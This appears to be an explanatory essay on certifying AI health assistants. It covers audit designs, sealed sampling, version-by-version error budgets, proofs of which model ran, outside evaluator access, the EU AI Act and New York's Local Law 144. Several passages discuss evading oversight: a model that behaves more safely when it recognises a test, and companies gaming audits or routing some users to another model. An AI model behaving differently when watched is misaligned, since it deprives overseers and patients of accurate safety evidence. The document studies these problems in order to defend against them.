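The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, so the clinic can check whether two files match by comparing their fingerprints, without seeing the weights. But the fingerprint doesn't show that this file produced the replies patients received. A company that builds on another firm's model through an API can't compute the fingerprint because it never has the weights, so the firm that runs the model would have to supply it.

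The confidence entry is especially easy to abuse. Suppose the assistant fails in exactly 1% of conversations, and each audit has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company runs ten audits, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The company could then publish only a passing audit, and nothing in it would look wrong.

deVadoss proposes mechanisms against three other kinds of abuse: a false description of the users, a model that recognises tests, and repeated certification. Most of his results, which are all synthetic, assume a failure limit of 5% and an audit of 400 tests.

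### A false description of the users

If an auditor tests the mix of conversations that the company declares, the company can improve its result by overstating the easy ones. deVadoss would have a regulator compare the declaration with the conversations that actually arrive. Each arriving conversation gets a score,

S = Σ (declared share of type i − xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is 1 if the conversation is of type i and 0 otherwise. The company pays a penalty proportional to the average score, which is lowest when it declares the true mix. A false declaration raises the average by the sum of the squared differences between the declared and true shares.

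For example, suppose the true mix is 70% minor, 20% moderate and 10% severe questions, but the company declares 90%, 8% and 2%. The extra score is 0.2² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.061. If each unit of score costs the company five times what the certificate is worth to it, the lie costs about 30% of the certificate's value. The company therefore gains from lying only if the lie raises its chance of certification by more than 30 percentage points.

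As written, the penalty would also be large for honest companies, because even a true declaration has an average score of 0.46 here. The regulator could instead charge only for the squared gap between the declared and observed mixes. The incentive to be honest would be the same, and an honest company would pay almost nothing.

deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight types of conversation. With no penalty, the true mix was the company's best choice in only 2.4% of them, and systems that broke the limit won a certificate 45.7% of the time. With a penalty of ten times the certificate's value per unit of score, they won one 0.2% of the time, about the same as if every company had been honest. The theorem behind the method promises much less. With that penalty and the simulation's range of failure rates, it allows a false mix to hide up to 4.9 percentage points of failure, nearly as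 much as the 5% limit itself.

This penalty hardly protects small groups, which gives the clinic another reason to doubt it. Suppose teenagers account for 2% of conversations and the company declares it has none. The squared gap is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, so even the tenfold penalty reduces the certificate's value by less than 1%. With failure rates of 20% for teenagers and 0.5% for everyone else, the lie would lower the apparent overall rate from 0.89% to 0.5%.

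Somebody also has to observe the real mix of conversations. deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms and app stores could do this, and they could require a valid certificate as a condition of service. They may know how many conversations an assistant has, but they would have to read and classify intimate messages to learn how many involve a teenager in crisis. He leaves open who would supervise the platforms.

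### Audits drawn secretly from real traffic

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and some models recognise even replayed conversations. deVadoss's sealed audit uses conversations that users are having anyway:

1. Before the audit period starts, the auditor randomly picks which of the coming conversations to examine, such as the 12th, the 85th and the 310th.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment, which is a string computed from this list and a secret random number. Nobody can read the list from the string, and the auditor can't change the list without breaking the match.
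3. The assistant answers its users as usual.
4. Independent experts judge the chosen conversations.
5. The auditor reveals the list and the secret number, and anyone can check that they produce the published string.

To show how secrecy affects an audit, deVadoss considers a system that fails 6% of the time in use but only 2.4% of the time when it recognises a test. It should not pass under a 5% limit. Its probability of passing is 0.743 if it recognises every test, 0.087 if it recognises half of them, and 0.002 in a sealed audit. These probabilities are exact, but the drop to 2.4% is an assumption.

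Drawing conversations from a log afterwards would hide the test from the model just as well. The commitment guards against an auditor who looks at the conversations first and chooses the ones that went well.

The clinic could seal a sample of its teenage patients' conversations, which avoids having to find a small group among all users. The clinic would need the patients' permission, a complete log that the company can't edit, and experts whom the company doesn't control. deVadoss acknowledges that a company in charge of the verdicts could corrupt the whole procedure. Even if the company doesn't know which conversations count, it may know when an audit period begins and could run a more cautious configuration until it ends. The auditor can prevent this by sampling throughout the life of the certificate.

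A sealed audit requires patients to use the assistant before anyone has certified it, and no statistical design removes this drawback. For a first certificate, the clinic could have a clinician check each reply before the patient sees it, and judge the assistant on its original replies. That would be slow, and patients might behave differently if they knew a person was reading.

### Certifying every new version

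Because a change of configuration can void a result, a company that often updates its assistant needs many certificates, each with its own risk of error. deVadoss compares three ways of handling this risk, which he calls an error budget. He simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 versions, in which 70% of versions failed 2% of the time and the rest failed 5% of the time, just enough to be unacceptable.

| Schedule | Risk allowed for each version | Acceptable versions certified | Sequences with a false certificate |
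|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | Half the previous version's risk | 21% | 1% |
| Fixed reset | The full 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | Part of a budget that grows when a version passes and shrinks when one fails | 92% | 34% |

Halving keeps the total risk below 5% however many versions there are. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine published in 2008, instead roughly limits the share of certificates that are false. Resetting beat alpha-investing here on both measures, and a smaller share of its certificates were false, although deVadoss says that resetting "gives nothing". Alpha-investing has the advantage that its guarantee would still hold if most of the versions were unsafe.

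Halving did badly largely because every simulated audit had the same 400 tests. It is less of a problem for a company that can run longer audits. For the clinic's 1% limit, each halving adds about 69 clean tests, so the first version needs 368, the second 437 and the tenth 988. If the company plans four versions a year, it could instead give each a quarter of the 5% risk, which requires 437 clean tests per version.

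The regulator would have to keep one risk budget for each firm, because a firm could otherwise get a new budget by presenting an update as a new product. deVadoss would let the firm divide its budget among its products as it likes, provided the parts don't add up to more than the total.

When a certificate lapses, patients also need an alternative. In another of his simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. Monitoring the system and switching to a fallback, such as a human service, cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if each task handled by the fallback counted as a fifth of a failure, the total loss was slightly higher than from leaving the system running. A regulator who counts only failures would always favour switching the assistant off, even if the clinic's teenagers then waited weeks for an appointment.

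### Proving which model ran

A company can prove that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like the auditor's commitment to a list. A program then turns the model's calculation into a very long set of equations, which all hold only if every step was correct. The checker tests random combinations of these equations, which would almost certainly reveal a false step. This is called a zero-knowledge proof because the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

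Proofs for large models are still slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took under 15 minutes to prove a full calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per test, proving 299 tests would take about 75 hours, which is practical for an audit but far too slow for everyday messages. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 650 billion parameters would need over 12 hours per test. Such proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they cover a rounded version of the model, which may not give exactly the same replies as the one in service.

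In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues showed how to combine proofs of individual outputs into a proof that a private model reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on a given dataset. FairProof, which Yadav and colleagues published the same year, lets a lender prove to an applicant that a small neural network would treat similar people alike. Neither method has been shown to work on a model as large as a commercial assistant. A proof of this kind would confirm that the committed model wrote all 773 replies in the clinic's audit, but the clinic would still have to trust that the prompts came from its patients and that the pediatricians judged the replies well.

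Trusted hardware requires much less computation. A special processor signs a statement of which program and weights it loaded, and the clinic checks the signature. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this protection slowed typical language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7%. But the clinic has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

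An auditor who has a copy of the weights can use a simpler check. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) stores a compact record of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The auditor reruns the conversation and compares the records. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

### Comparing replies

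An outsider with only ordinary access can compare the assistant's replies now with those it gave during the audit. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. It collects replies to the same prompts from both versions, measures how similar pairs of replies are, and calculates

D = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

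If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates D each time.

The test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compression and further fine-tuning, using an average of ten replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave replies that did not match the weights Meta had released. The clinic therefore has good reason to check, although a service that fails to match is not necessarily less safe.

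A match is weaker evidence. Let δ be the largest difference, averaged over prompts, between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of replies. Then

new failure rate ≤ audited failure rate + δ.

To keep a certificate with a 1% limit, the clinic would need δ to be no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. A test that finds no difference in ten replies per prompt is far too weak to show that. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found that tests based only on text work poorly when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. For example, a company could route only its under-18 accounts to a cheaper model, and a tester with an adult account would not notice. The clinic should run the comparison from accounts that the service treats as under 18, and keep some of the prompts secret.

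### What outside evaluators can see now

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

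Customer data remain off limits, however. METR can study how Anthropic assesses risk, but it can't draw a random sample of teenagers' conversations with Claude, for example, so it couldn't run a sealed audit for any group of users. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and it needs approval to publish.

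OpenAI followed in November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Freedom to choose tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
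| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Runs its own tests on selected models |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can use some of its own tests on the models available to it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these assessments aims to measure failures among a group of users. Transluce comes closest to being able to do so, because it could in principle simulate fifteen-year-olds and test the models it can reach with them. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it explains that the pilot lasts six weeks, that OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, and that it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge the findings.

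Critics expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the evaluators' staff and chooses which employees they may talk to. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its point about standards is fair, since even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks only for "appropriate" access without defining it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

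Time also limits what outsiders can check. Before this programme, three outside researchers investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's models in July. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

Evaluators also need funding. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

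The clinic needs much less than METR has. It could check most entries in the certificate with a log of its own patients' conversations, notice of every configuration change and the right to publish the result. It can ask for all three in its contract with the company, and pay the pediatricians itself.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will give some customers information about specific groups, but later than first planned. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the health assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.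 If it gives only general wellness advice, the high-risk duties may not apply.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires the technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. The instructions for customers must include performance for those groups "when appropriate", and the training and testing data must suit those groups. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

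These duties cover only groups within the intended purpose, so they don't oblige the provider to test a group outside it that a customer names later. The Act also sets no maximum failure rate or confidence level, so a provider could report a figure for teenagers based on 20 conversations. Technical standards may eventually be more precise. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), and the postponement is meant partly to allow time to write them.

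deVadoss criticises the Act's assessments for having no stated confidence and no expiry. He is right about confidence but too sweeping about expiry. Where an outside body issues a certificate, the Act limits it to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for listed uses. But companies can assess most of the listed uses themselves, and no such limit applies to those assessments.

The Act's rule on modified models is also too loose for a statistical certificate. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. deVadoss would count any configuration change as substantial. Under the Act, a company that described monthly fine-tuning in its first assessment might never need another, although fine-tuning on harmless data can make a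 model much less safe. If the clinic itself makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the one the company started from. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which is far more than fine-tuning a health assistant uses.

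A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The company could therefore launch its assistant in early 2028 and avoid the rules until it makes such a change.

Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendments let providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission previously covered only high-risk systems. The change would help an auditor test groups defined by ethnicity or illness. Age isn't in the sensitive category, so ordinary data protection law governs the clinic's list of teenagers.

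The amendments also no longer require providers to follow a Commission template for their plans to monitor systems in use, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Plans in different formats will probably be harder for an outsider to compare.

### New York's experience with mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits that compare groups since July 2023. An employer can use software to help decide whom to hire or promote only if the software has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If white men have the highest rate, at 30%, and 18% of Black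 women are selected, the ratio for Black women is 0.6.

This is stricter than the AI Act in some ways. The audit expires after a year, the public can read the summary, and the rules name the groups, including combinations that a company might prefer not to examine. But the rules don't include age, and an employer may keep using a tool however low its ratios are. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate. The auditor could therefore omit the ratio for a group only slightly smaller than the assistant's teenagers.

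Few employers have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that had no duty under it. An employer with poor ratios also has a reason to decide it isn't covered, so the published audits may well show better results than the missing ones would.

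Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about software if nobody has told them it was used.
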